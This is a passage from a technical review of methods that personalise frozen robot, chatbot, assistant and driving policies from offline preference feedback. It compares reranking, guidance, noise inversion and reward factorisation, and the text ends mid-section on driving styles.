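PreferenceFlow succeeded in 181 of 200 trials, full fine-tuning in 169, and the frozen policy in 138. The gap between PreferenceFlow and the frozen policy is far too large to be luck. PreferenceFlow's lead over fine-tuning is a little under two standard errors, so it could be chance, but matching fine-tuning without changing the policy's weights would still be useful.

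The table is weaker evidence against Q-Guided Flow and FlowDAgger. Tang and colleagues trained the value network for Q-Guided Flow on 50 failed attempts and 50 successful demonstrations, labelled only by outcome, whereas Zhou and colleagues mostly used datasets of 100 million recorded steps. With so few attempts, it is hard to learn from outcome labels where an insertion went wrong, which a takeover shows directly. The FlowDAgger software needed complete chunks of 50 actions, or 1.7 seconds, so it could not use shorter takeovers.

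PreferenceFlow improved success with few corrections. With 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 episodes per task, mean success was 78.5, 83.5, 87, 89 and 90.5 per cent. The first ten episodes contained about 20 to 50 seconds of human control and provided almost half of the total gain. But the preference model also trained on 50 complete expert demonstrations per task, through the zero-gradient penalty, and the researchers didn't vary that number.

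As a check, they reversed the labels of randomly chosen pairs. Success fell to 63.5 per cent, so the gain depended on the labels' content. The robot had 11 fewer successes than with the frozen policy alone, too small a difference to prove that bad labels were worse than no guidance.

### Why picking from five samples did as well

The simplest alternative to guidance is reranking. At each decision, Tang and colleagues sampled five action chunks from the frozen policy, and the robot carried out the one with the highest preference score. Reranking succeeded in 92 per cent of trials. It had three more successes in 200 trials than guidance, so the two are indistinguishable.

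Reranking can only choose among movements that the frozen policy samples, so the policy must already have been producing good ones fairly often but lacked a way to select them. If each sample has a 0.3 probability of being a suitable chunk, five samples include at least one 83 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent at a probability of 0.01.

Reranking also avoids the problem with slopes, because it uses only the order of the scores, which is what the Bradley–Terry loss trains. The researchers did not test whether it would work with a model trained without the penalties, but it seems likely. However wrong the scores are, the robot still carries out a chunk that the frozen policy produced. If no scores tie, picking the best of n samples has a KL divergence from the frozen policy of exactly

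ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 0.81 per decision for five samples. Guidance has no such built-in limit, and a bad gradient can push a chunk anywhere.

Zhou and colleagues got a less favourable result for reranking on simulated manipulation tasks. Reranking four samples did worse than guidance, while reranking 16 did slightly better but required far more computation. Reranking four guided samples matched reranking 16 unguided ones. The studies probably differ because Tang and colleagues' frozen policy imitated experts, while Zhou and colleagues' imitated recordings of mixed quality, in which good actions were presumably rarer.

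Reranking therefore seems the sensible method to try first. A developer can check offline whether it could work by sampling several chunks in recorded states and seeing whether they differ in the way the user cares about. If all the chunks are equally rough, choosing among them won't make the robot gentle. Guidance may then help, although *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026), which combines guidance with selection, notes that its steering only reshapes movements close to the policy's own proposals.

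### Finding the noise behind a correction

For a given state, the starting noise completely determines the action chunk. *FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this to turn each human correction into the noise that would have produced it.

The program works backwards from the correction, undoing one sampling step at a time. A forward step is x_{k+1} = x_k + δ · v(x_k), so undoing it requires the direction at x_k, which is the unknown. The program starts with x_{k+1} as its guess for x_k and repeatedly improves it:

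new guess = x_{k+1} − δ · v(old guess).

Suppose v(x) = 2x and δ = 0.1, so that a forward step moves x from 1 to 1.2. The successive guesses when working back from 1.2 are 0.96, 1.008, 0.998 and so on, approaching 1. Stopping at 0.96 leaves a small error, but such errors build up over ten steps. On a simulated assembly task, the success rate was 59 per cent with one guess per step and 87 per cent with five, compared with 64 per cent for the frozen policy.

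A small network then learns to predict the recovered noise from the state, and its output replaces the random draw. Half of each training batch comes from corrections and half from the policy's own successful attempts, which keep the network from overfitting to a few corrected moments.

Murray and colleagues tested the method on eight real tasks with 5 to 20 corrected episodes each. The success rate rose from 13 to 80 per cent at packing a toolbox after ten episodes, and from 60 to 72 per cent at inserting a plug after twenty. The method matched or beat full fine-tuning on seven of the eight tasks. In *Rho*, Bagaria, Chen and colleagues (2026) built the same kind of noise network into a family of robot models. With 15 corrected episodes per task, successes rose from 9 to 21 out of 30 at assembling test tubes and from 20 to 28 out of 30 at inserting plugs. They collected the corrections on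 the same ten difficult arrangements of objects that they used for testing, so the gains may not carry over to other arrangements.

In *FlowDAgger*, people corrected the robot, trained the noise network and ran the robot again, so they made later corrections to the adapted policy. This breaks the condition of no new trials. The inversion doesn't require this loop, so a developer could apply it once to a fixed set of recordings.

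Keeping the weights frozen mostly preserved the robot's other skills. After Murray and colleagues adapted a simulated robot to hammering, its average success on five other tasks fell from 96 to 88 per cent, while full fine-tuning reduced it to 2 per cent. But success on one of these, a pushing task, fell from 96 to 56 per cent, because the noise network also chose the noise for that task. A developer can fully reverse this loss by returning to random noise, and could use the network only for the task it was trained on.

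### Whether this is personal taste

The insertion results show that recorded corrections can repair a policy's errors. They don't show that corrections can teach it to do a task one person's way, because everyone who asks a robot to plug in a cable wants the same result. Tang and colleagues had also fine-tuned all of the policy's weights on 50 demonstrations of each task before freezing it, so it was not an unmodified general model. Collecting the corrections then required a running robot and someone able to do the insertion. *RoboPrompt* (2026) recruited six first-time users to steer a robot live, but it measured their progress in inserting bread into a toaster, which is also a goal everyone shares.

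*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses the term *execution preferences* for wishes about how a robot performs a task, as opposed to what it accomplishes. In *LIBERO-PeRM*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated benchmark that scores task success and preference satisfaction separately. They gave π0.5 ordinary tasks along with a written preference about the movement, such as speeding up or keeping away from an object. It completed 97.5 per cent of the tasks but scored only 24.4 per cent for satisfying the preference. Even that score may overstate how well it followed the preferences. Each successful run was graded 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for satisfaction, and the overall satisfaction score is a quarter of the success rate, so most or all of the successful runs probably got ¼, the lowest grade above zero.

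Fine-tuning a LoRA adapter on demonstrations of the preferences raised satisfaction to 85.4 per cent, but satisfaction was only 43.4 per cent when the objects were in an unfamiliar layout. The researchers defined these preferences, and the benchmark involves no real robot.

PreferenceFlow could in principle learn a user's personal preferences. A user might take over during an insertion that was going to succeed but was rougher than they liked, and the label would then reflect that preference. None of the correction studies tried this.

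### Eight people and a feeding robot

*Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing real differences between users. The method adds a small network after the frozen policy to alter each action before the robot carries it out. To train this network, the method runs the frozen policy and samples ten actions in each state it visits, then ranks them once by the policy's probabilities and once by the user's preference model. One loss keeps each altered action close to the original. Another pulls the altered version of the policy's most probable action towards the preference model's top-ranked action, the second most probable towards the second-ranked, and so on.

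The first tests of this method used invented users in simulation. A cautious user cared more about low speed, light force and not spilling food, and an impatient one cared less about low speed and light force. On the feeding task, the frozen policy succeeded in 90 per cent of the cautious user's tests and 89 per cent of the impatient user's. Adding the network lowered these rates to 83 and 84 per cent, while fine-tuning the policy with the same preference models instead lowered them to 69 and 75 per cent.

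Eight people then let a real robot arm feed them with a spoon. Each compared 10 pairs of movements in person and another 190 on video, and the researchers trained a separate preference model for each participant. The participants then tried the original policy, a fine-tuned policy and the frozen policy with the added network, three times each in random order. They rated the frozen policy with the added network significantly higher than the other two, both for overall satisfaction and for how personalised it felt.

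They also found the fine-tuned robot more personalised than the original but no more satisfying. It might, for example, slow down for a cautious user but then stop the spoon too far from the mouth. This is good evidence for keeping the policy frozen, because losing some of the original skill seems to have cancelled out the benefit of personalisation.

However, the ratings don't show that each robot suited its own user in particular. If all eight people wanted a slower spoon, one shared improvement could have led to the same ratings. A better test would have participants also try the versions trained for other people, without knowing which was theirs.

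Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*, studied preferences that are more likely to differ between people, such as which ingredients they want in a meal. Users fine-tuned a robot arm to make their own recipes. The method updates the policy's weights, so it contrasts with methods that keep the agent frozen. Its main purpose is privacy, because anyone who runs a personalised robot can learn its owner's habits by watching it. The method therefore ties each person's preferences to a key, such as a password, and without the right key the robot returns to roughly its original behaviour.

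### Behaviour the frozen policy almost never shows

If the frozen policy almost never makes the movement a user wants, reranking has nothing to select. PrefPI, which taught a robot arm to carry a cube along a higher path, deals with this by updating the policy and running new trials in every round, so it neither keeps the policy frozen nor works offline.

Rho and colleagues train one network to behave in two ways. With a special marker in its instruction, it imitates the preferred attempts, and without the marker it imitates all the successful attempts so far. At each sampling step, the program exaggerates the difference between the two directions:

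v = v_all + w · (v_preferred − v_all).

With w = 1, the robot would just imitate the preferred attempts. In simulation, the researchers used w = 5. Suppose, for simplicity, that path heights follow bell curves of equal width, centred on 11 cm for all attempts and 12 cm for the preferred ones. The exaggerated policy would then centre on 11 + 5 × 1 = 16 cm. The robot makes new attempts with this policy, some with higher paths than any before, and the selection begins again.

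On the real robot, this cut the time to move the cube from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds after 150 attempts. When the preference was for throwing the cube, the distance grew about 4.5 times. The success rate mostly stayed above 90 per cent. In simulated comparisons with the same number of labels, a method that steered only the starting noise and one that only imitated the preferred attempts both hardly changed the behaviour.

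Strong steering reduced task success most on a simulated lifting task, where the success rate dropped to roughly 30 per cent. The initial policy's detours on that task barely varied, averaging 1.90 cm with a standard deviation of only 0.022 cm. The researchers then tested the effect of variety directly, using two policies trained on demonstrations centred on a height of 15 cm. The policy whose demonstrations ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm reached about 24 cm with over 85 per cent success. The one whose demonstrations ranged from 14 to 16 cm reached only about 20 cm, and its success fell to around 50 per cent.

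In the simulated experiments with π0.5, a program ranked the attempts by a measurement such as the greatest height, so those results don't reflect a particular person's taste either. The finding about variety should still matter for frozen policies, since varied demonstrations would also give reranking more to choose from.

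## Chatbots and tool-using assistants

The methods for robots and simulated cars also apply to chatbots once their terms are redefined. The language model is the frozen policy, each token it writes is an action, and a complete reply is a trajectory. The offline feedback is a record of which reply a user picked in each of several pairs.

Trial and error is much less dangerous for a chatbot than for a car, since a bad reply usually wastes only a few seconds, but readers have limited patience for it. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people in 75 countries held live conversations with 21 language models. PRISM has only about 20 comparisons per person. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained ordinary reward models on up to 40 comparisons from individual PRISM users, and their predictions were little better than chance. A chatbot that has to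 learn from so few comparisons also needs to use information from other users.

### Shared features, personal weights

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of using a single reward model for everyone with an example in which 51 per cent of users prefer one of two replies and 49 per cent prefer the other. A chatbot that always gives the more popular reply disappoints 49 per cent of users every time, while one that alternates disappoints everyone about half the time.

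Reward factorisation gives each user a personal reward function that has only a few adjustable numbers:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y).

Here φ(x, y) is a short list of feature scores for reply y to prompt x, and every user shares the same features. The weights w_u belong to user u. In the simplest version, a frozen model converts the prompt and reply into an embedding e(x, y), a list of several thousand numbers, and a matrix V condenses it into K features. For a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, let Δ = e(x, y⁺) − e(x, y⁻). Then

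P(y⁺ preferred) = σ(Δᵀ V w_u),

which is the Bradley–Terry model with a personal score.

Training has two stages. The first fits V and the weights of all the training users together, using comparisons that carry an anonymous label for the person who made them. The second freezes V and fits only w_u for a new user, which is ordinary logistic regression and a convex problem. The first stage is not convex because V and the weights are multiplied together.

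For example, suppose the two features are brevity and warmth. A new user sees ten pairs of replies that differ only in brevity, by one unit, and picks the shorter reply eight times. The best-fitting weight satisfies σ(w₁) = 0.8, so w₁ = ln 4, or about 1.39. In ten pairs that differ only in warmth, by one unit, she picks the warmer reply four times, so w₂ = ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41.

In a new pair, the first reply is one unit shorter and two units warmer than the second. The score difference is 1 × 1.39 − 2 × 0.41, or about 0.58, so the predicted probability that she picks the first reply is 0.64. For a user who likes long, warm replies, with weights of −0.5 for shortness and 1 for warmth, the same pair has a score difference of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. Real pairs usually differ in several features, so the program has to fit the weights jointly.

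The labels that identify users matter a great deal during training. Barreto and colleagues also trained a reward model without them, then adjusted only its last layer for each new user. The adjusted model did no better than the original. Its features apparently described only what people agree on, so reweighting them could not capture where users disagree.

Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how much training accuracy can overstate accuracy on new data. Part of this bound shrinks only as the number of people, m, grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√m, no matter how many questions each person answers. For a fixed labelling budget, the bound is tightest with one answer from each of as many people as possible. That is hard to follow literally, since a single answer gives almost no information about a person's weights, but the result still favours recruiting more people over asking the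 same people more questions.

### Three versions and their results

Barreto and colleagues call their version a reward-feature model. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) call theirs PReF in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and Bose and colleagues call theirs LoRe. The main results for new users are as follows.

| Method | Comparisons per new user | New users | Result | Alternative |
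|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model | 10 | 500 simulated | about 70% of choices predicted | chance, with the ten choices in a chatbot's prompt |
| PReF | 10 | PRISM users, answers partly simulated | 80.2% win rate over unpersonalised replies | 61.9%, with users' own written instructions |
| PReF | 15 | 28 volunteers | 67% win rate over GPT-4o | – |
| LoRe | 9 | 1,000 simulated | 93.3% of choices predicted | 86.4%, one reward model for all |
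| LoRe | 50 | 20 people who rated summaries | 66.2% of choices predicted | 60.0%, one reward model for all |
| LoRe | about 4 | 643 people in PRISM | 71.0% of choices predicted | 61.0%, one reward model for all |

Barreto and colleagues simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a reply, such as its length or number of adverbs. They did not give the model these properties, so it had to learn its own features. With 32 or more features, its accuracy hardly fell as the users became more varied, and 30 comparisons were enough for it to adapt well. More flexible models, which passed the features through a small neural network, did poorly with ten comparisons, probably because they had too many parameters to fit.

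In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues simulated users with publicly available reward models. These had learned from real people's choices, though each reflected the average of a group. With 50 comparisons, the reward-feature model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases.

To stabilise the first training stage, Shenfeld and colleagues started from a singular value decomposition of the table of users' answers, a standard way to find the main patterns in a table, and penalised large weights. Without either step, results varied much more between training runs.

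PReF can also choose which questions to ask. It looks for the direction in feature space that is most uncertain given the user's earlier answers, then generates two replies that differ in that direction. With questions chosen this way, it needed 15 answers to match the results of more than 40 answers to random questions. Choosing questions requires a user who is present to answer them, but the fitting step works equally well on old comparisons.

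The best direct evidence that people like the results comes from a test with 28 volunteers. Each compared 30 pairs of replies, without knowing that the pairs were divided into two sets. Their answers to the first 15 set the weights, and each of the other 15 paired a personalised rewrite with GPT-4o's original reply. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rewrites' win rate runs from 57.4 to 76.6 per cent, so the volunteers clearly preferred them. But, as in the feeding-robot study, nobody compared their own version with one made for somebody else, so a shared taste, say for shorter replies, could explain much of the gain.

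PReF's results on PRISM depend more on simulation. The method needs several people's opinions of the same pair of replies, which PRISM doesn't contain, so the researchers used language models to generate 50 opinions per prompt. A language model also judged the final replies.

LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM in the table is not good evidence of personalisation. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that LoRe's released code stored each chosen reply as plain text and each rejected reply as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could tell them apart by the brackets. After they corrected this fault, LoRe's accuracy on held-out pairs fell from about 98 to about 59 per cent, no better than a general reward model. They report that correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates that the fault affected the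 published accuracies.

LoRe also requires the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1, so with only one feature it ranks replies the same way for every user. On simulated users with opposite tastes, Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe with one feature predicted 51 per cent of choices, while a version that allowed negative weights predicted 89 per cent. With two features, LoRe did as well as that version, presumably because one feature could be the reverse of the other.

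### What the features turn out to represent

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, separates what users share from what distinguishes them. It writes each user's weights as

w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where w̄ is common to everyone and δ_u is personal. If the researchers set every δ_u to zero after training, what remains is a single reward model for the whole group. The resulting loss of accuracy measures how much the personal part contributed.

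On real data, the personal part contributed nothing measurable. Community Alignment is a collection of comparisons by people in five countries, and Eldagla and colleagues used data from 200 of them, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The shared part correctly predicted roughly 67 per cent of held-out choices, against 64 per cent for a general reward model. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even without the penalty on δ_u or among only people with at least 250 comparisons. They found no reliable benefit from the personal part on PRISM either.

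Personal weights did not improve predictions for new users either. The shared part alone predicted 66.6 per cent of their choices, compared with 65.4 per cent after the program had fitted personal weights to five comparisons and 66.1 per cent after 50. With so few answers, the personal weights mostly fitted noise.

A method that cannot detect personal taste would give the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on data with known differences in taste. In a simulated population with conflicting tastes, each user's own weights predicted 91 per cent of choices, while one set of weights for everybody predicted 52 per cent. They also altered the embeddings of real PRISM replies so that two groups of users had opposite preferences. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. The method would therefore have detected a strong preference of this form, but it might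 miss a weaker one or one that changes with the topic. The study also used only one model to produce the embeddings.

The choice of test data matters for reward factorisation, which works well when researchers give simulated users distinct tastes. In two large sets of real comparisons, however, the learned features seem to describe mainly what most people consider a good reply. The users may have had personal tastes, but the pairs of replies didn't differ in ways that would reveal them.

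Naming the individual features, which are the columns of V, is also risky. Instead of weights of 1.39 for brevity and −0.41 for warmth, a program could have learned the features "brevity plus warmth" and "brevity minus warmth", with weights of 0.49 and 0.90, and made the same predictions. Only the combined direction V w_u has a definite meaning.

Eldagla and colleagues compared the shared direction V w̄ with directions for eleven named concepts, which they obtained by having a language model write contrasting replies. The shared direction matched seven concepts better than chance, including confidence, helpfulness and fluency, but only weakly, with cosine similarities below 0.08, where 1 is a perfect match. The length of a reply predicted almost nothing. Names for these features are at best rough guides, partly because the concept directions depend on which language model writes the replies.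 When a different model wrote them for six of the concepts, the new directions had an average similarity of only 0.67 to the old ones, and the two directions for "repetition" pointed opposite ways.

Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the main dimensions of PReF's features, and it produced labels such as "informal versus formal". These labels closely resembled the traits the researchers had used to create the simulated users, so this is the favourable case.

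### From a score to a reply

The simplest way to use a fitted w_u is to rerank several complete replies. With the weights from the example, a reply with brevity 1 and warmth −1 scores 1.80, and one with brevity 1 and warmth 2 scores 0.58, so the first ranks higher. Reranking requires only the text of the replies, so PReF could personalise a commercial model without using its internal probabilities.

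Barreto and colleagues reranked up to 40 replies from two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. As the number of candidates grew, simulated users more often preferred the reply chosen by the personalised reward-feature model to the one chosen by a general reward model. By the formula for best-of-n selection, the distribution of replies chosen from 40 candidates has a KL divergence of 2.7 from the frozen model's, measured over the whole reply.

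The other way is to apply the score while the model writes. In principle, the exponential formula for combining a frozen policy with a score applies to whole replies, but nobody can calculate its normalising constant Z because it is a sum over every possible reply. Token-by-token decoding instead applies the formula to each next token, scoring every candidate token given the text so far. This only approximates the formula for whole replies. For example, normalising at each step does not account for the fact that a token may look concise but begin a sentence that the model can finish only at length.

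### Drift

Kim and colleagues apply the score token by token without training a reward model at all. Their features come from a second, smaller language model and a list of about 40 attributes, such as "concise", "emotional" and "formal". To measure how emotional a reply is, the program calculates how probable the small model finds it under two instructions, "You are an AI assistant" and "You are an emotional AI assistant". The feature is the difference between the log-probabilities:

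r_i(x, y) = ln π(y | x, s_i) − ln π(y | x, s₀),

where s_i is the instruction with the attribute and s₀ is the plain one. If the word "emotional" makes the reply more probable, the feature is positive.

For each attribute, the program then subtracts the feature's value for the rejected reply from its value for the preferred one in each of the user's comparisons, and adds up the results. It scales these totals so that their squares add up to 1, and uses them as the weights. For one PRISM participant, who said they used chatbots only for language learning, the average differences included 1.46 for "concise", −1.19 for "old-fashioned", −1.10 for "exclamatory" and −1.09 for "proverb". If these were the only attributes, the weights would be 0.60, −0.49, −0.45 and −0.45.

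This needs no iterative fitting, and each new comparison is added to the totals. Kim and colleagues derive the rule from the Bradley–Terry model by arguing that a larger score difference always means a higher probability. That is true of one comparison, but over many comparisons, the weights that maximise the sum of differences are generally not the ones that make the user's answers most likely. In particular, the rule ignores overlap. If a user likes formal replies, "formal" and "respectful" may both get a high weight, and the rule then counts nearly the same preference twice.

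To write a reply, the program keeps the seven attributes with the largest weights, positive or negative. At each step it adds

(1/β) Σ p_i (h_i − h₀)

to the large model's logits, which are its scores for the next token before they become probabilities. Here β again sets the price of departing from the frozen model, p_i is the weight of attribute i, h_i contains the small model's logits under the attribute's instruction, and h₀ contains those under the plain one.

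Suppose the large model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible tokens. The word "concise" lowers the small model's logit for the first token by 0.5, raises the second by 0.5 and leaves the third unchanged. With a weight of 0.6 and β = 0.5, the program multiplies the first probability by e^(−0.6) and the second by e^(0.6). After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.34, 0.56 and 0.10, so the second token is now the most likely.

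Kim and colleagues tested the complete system on personas played by GPT-4, with 100 comparisons for each. Drift's replies beat the unmodified model's 61 to 63 per cent of the time, according to a GPT-based judge and a reward model trained on thousands of the persona's choices. Reranking ten replies with an ordinary reward model trained on the same 100 comparisons won only 52 to 54 per cent of the time, though such models fail with so little data. The experiment therefore shows that Drift's scores were better, but not whether reranking with those scores would have worked as well as steering every token.

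For real users, Kim and colleagues report predictions of the users' choices and a few sample replies, but no ratings of new replies. An early version of the paper stated that Drift significantly outperformed standard training from human feedback, but the published abstract describes its performance as comparable.

Steering adds a moderate amount of computation. At each token, the large model runs once and the small model runs once per attribute, plus once for the plain instruction. If the small model needs an eighth as much computation per run, steering with seven attributes takes twice as much as an unpersonalised reply. Writing ten replies and scoring them with the small model takes more than eleven times as much as an unpersonalised reply. The two models must use the same tokeniser, and the developer needs access to the large model's logits. Steering also made the choice of token less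 certain, raising average entropy from about 0.27 to 0.63 bits. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the choice to the more probable tokens, so that the model doesn't pick an unreliable one.

### EXACT

Drift gives each user one set of weights for all topics. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026) argue in *EXACT* that this is too rigid. In one of their examples, a user preferred numbered steps for a lasagne recipe but flowing prose for advice on last-minute studying. Many people would want a recipe in steps, so this may not be a personal quirk, but a single weight for "structured" would still get one of the two wrong.

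EXACT uses a list of 42 attributes, mostly the same as Drift's. For each past comparison, it looks for the attributes that, when added to the prompt, most increase the model's log-probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one:

maximise ln π(y⁺ | x, A) − ln π(y⁻ | x, A),

where A is a set of up to k attributes, normally three. Testing every set of three would take 11,480 evaluations. EXACT instead picks the best single attribute, then the best one to add to it, and so on, which takes 123. On the summarisation data, this shortcut reached 90 to 97 per cent of the best possible value.

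All of that happens offline. When the user sends a new prompt, the program finds the most similar past prompt and appends its attributes to the new one, for example "Attributes: Direct, Concise, Analytic". The frozen model then writes its reply as usual. The search and the extra step take 5.27 per cent of the total response time, far less than Drift's decoding. The method also needs no second language model for writing and no access to logits during the conversation.

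Yu and colleagues used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to compare EXACT with a separate reward model for each user, a prompt containing the user's past choices, and Drift. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | PRISM: Llama | PRISM: Gemma | PRISM: Qwen | Summaries: Llama | Summaries: Gemma | Summaries: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
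| Past choices in the prompt | 57.2 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 57.5 | 63.6 | 54.0 |
| Drift | 59.0 | 61.3 | 56.2 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 55.6 |
| Reward model per user | 54.8 | 58.9 | 49.6 | 54.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |
| EXACT | 66.6 | 65.9 | 66.4 | 65.1 | 66.0 | 60.3 |

EXACT led in five of the six columns. The sixth result may be an error, because the appendix lists 60.75 per cent for EXACT, while the main table lists that figure for the reward model. Accuracy on the summaries fell by 6 to 9 points when each user had one fixed set of attributes instead of attributes chosen by prompt similarity.

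The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Each PRISM run used ten users with about 20 comparisons each and held out a fifth of the comparisons, or around 40 pairs, for testing. With so few pairs, results should vary by seven or eight points between samples of users by chance. The paper reports standard deviations of about one point or less across its three samples. These are surprisingly small, so they are a poor guide to how certain the differences are.

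The comparison also lacks a strong general reward model. On a different set of PRISM pairs, Eldagla and colleagues' shared direction predicted 63 per cent of choices without personal information, so some of EXACT's advantage could come from attributes that most people value in a reply.

Gemini 3 Flash compared new replies in pairs and judged which better fitted each user's past choices. EXACT's summaries beat the unpersonalised model's 72 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 66 to 69 per cent for Drift and 64 to 71 per cent for the reward model. Each figure covers only 150 prompts from ten users, none of whom saw the results.

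### Live feedback and private adapters

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, tackle the case of a new user with no history. Their system starts with an untrained reward network and writes two replies to each request. For the first, it chooses the token with the highest value of

π_frozen(v) + ω · r(text so far, v),

where r is the network's score and ω sets the strength of personalisation. For the second, it adds a bonus for tokens whose effect on the score is uncertain. The user picks a reply, the network learns from the choice in the background, and the next pair reflects what it has learned.

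T-POP keeps the language model frozen but learns online, because the user's live choices drive both the learning and the next replies. Once the user stops giving feedback, it becomes an ordinary frozen system. In the experiments, GPT-4o simulated users who wanted replies that were creative, verbose, concise or uplifting. Qu and colleagues report that T-POP did better than existing methods and kept improving with more feedback. However, a preference for a single stated trait is much easier to learn than most people's preferences, and simulated users don't get tired of reading two versions of every reply.

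COPE, another decoding method, can work from old data but must train and store a separate adapter for each user, whereas Drift and EXACT store only a few numbers or words per person.

### Is it enough to tell the chatbot?

A user could also write down what they want, or the developer could paste the user's past choices into the prompt. Either is much easier than fitting a reward function, so a more elaborate method ought to outperform both to justify the extra work.

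In the one direct test, written instructions worked less well than PReF. PRISM's participants had each written a personal instruction for a chatbot, and Shenfeld and colleagues used these as prompts. The resulting replies beat unpersonalised ones 61.9 per cent of the time, while PReF's did so 76.7 per cent of the time after five comparisons and 80.2 per cent after ten. The result is plausible because people often find it hard to put their preferences into words. However, a language model again judged the replies, and PReF had learned its features from language models' judgements of PRISM replies.

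Putting a user's past choices in the prompt also did worse than other methods, though less consistently. In Barreto and colleagues' test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro saw ten of a simulated user's choices and predicted that user's other choices no better than chance, while the reward-feature model got about 70 per cent right. The test was hard for a chatbot, because few readers would guess from ten examples that someone likes adverbs and dislikes synonyms. In Yu and colleagues' tests, past choices in the prompt beat a separate reward model in five of six cases, and on Gemma's summaries they beat Drift by five points.

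EXACT beat a prompt containing past choices in all six cases, but it is also a form of prompting. It differs by translating those choices into a few words that suit the current request. Its result suggests that the simpler prompt is weaker because the model has to work out the pattern from a long transcript, which could run to 20,000 characters in these tests.

All of these comparisons used language models released in 2024. The models of late 2026 are much better at using long prompts, so the advantage of fitted methods may well have shrunk. A developer today could sensibly start with a short written description of the user's preferences, then try attributes chosen from past comparisons, and use fitted personal weights only if they predict held-out choices better than weights shared by all users.

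### From replies to actions

An assistant that books trains or sends email has to choose actions as well as words. Reranking still works if the assistant can draft several plans and score them before it carries one out. Token-by-token steering seems riskier, because a slightly less likely token changes the tone of ordinary prose but could change a date or an account number in a command to another program. A safer design would rank commands as complete units and steer only the text that people read.

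FABLE (2026) applies the second approach to actions by adding a small decision layer around an unchanged agent. Answers to onboarding questions set the layer's initial estimates about the user, and a feasibility filter restricts its choices.

Logistic regression offers a simple way to see how starting beliefs can work. The usual penalty on large weights pulls them towards zero, which amounts to assuming that a new user has no preferences. If the onboarding answers suggest weights of w₀, the program can pull towards those instead, by minimising

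Σ loss(w) + (λ/2) ‖w − w₀‖²,

where the sum runs over the user's comparisons so far. Suppose a traveller answers that she would pay more to avoid changing trains. With no comparisons, the assistant uses w₀ and favours direct trains. If she then repeatedly picks cheaper journeys with a change, the loss outweighs the penalty and the weights move. A larger λ makes the assistant slower to abandon her original answer.

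The filter has to come before the ranking because a preference score doesn't measure whether an action is possible. A sold-out direct train would still score highly. Limits that the user or developer has set, such as a maximum price, also belong in the filter, because a strong enough preference could otherwise override them.

In an assistant of this kind, only the starting beliefs are set offline, from answers the user gives before the agent has done anything. These answers are stated wishes rather than reactions to recorded behaviour, so they share the weakness of written instructions. A log of earlier bookings that the user accepted or rejected could supply comparisons without new trials. The layer is learning online once it updates after each new action.

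## Driving styles in autonomous vehicles

Two passengers going to the same place can want different driving styles. One may want a long gap to the car ahead, gentle acceleration and no overtaking, while the other may prefer to change lanes often and arrive sooner. They may also disagree about the route, but a navigation program can offer several routes and let the passenger pick. The studies below fix the route and vary how the car drives along it.

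### Measuring a style

Most measures of driving style come from the car's log. *Headway* is the gap to the vehicle ahead. *Time to collision* is that gap divided by the closing speed, so a car 20 metres behind another and gaining on it at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 4 seconds. *Jerk* is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. The same value can reflect different styles on different roads, since 80 km/h may be aggressive in a town and cautious on a motorway. *Driving Like Yourself* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore rescales each measure separately for each route.

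They had 50 people drive four one-kilometre routes in a simulator, repeating each route between two and eight times, and kept the ten measures that differed most between drivers. To compare two sets of drives, they used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y).

Here x and x′ are measurements from one set, y and y′ are from the other, and k is near 1 for similar measurements and near 0 for very different ones. The reported similarity score is 1/(1 + MMD), which is 1 for identical sets. Drives by the same person scored 0.941 on average, and drives by different people scored 0.681. People therefore seem to have recognisable styles, although picking the measures that best separated these drivers made that result more likely. The score also makes drivers look more alike than they are, because MMD can't exceed √2 and so even two completely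 different styles would score 0.41.

Public datasets often have coarser labels. *StyleDrive* (2025), a benchmark built on real-world driving, labels drives as aggressive, normal or conservative, and Dong and colleagues point out that it doesn't identify the drivers.

Researchers can also ask people to compare drives, as they do with other agents. In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a driving model with a continuous style value as an input, then use preference learning to find a driver's place on that scale. This resembles preference inversion with a single number, and it could work with a frozen policy and offline feedback. To save human effort, however, they also wrote rules that decide which of two drives is more aggressive. Other developers use a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to choose between drives. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*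 (2026), a survey, warns that such training works only as well as the comparisons reflect what people actually prefer.

### Whether people want a car that drives like them

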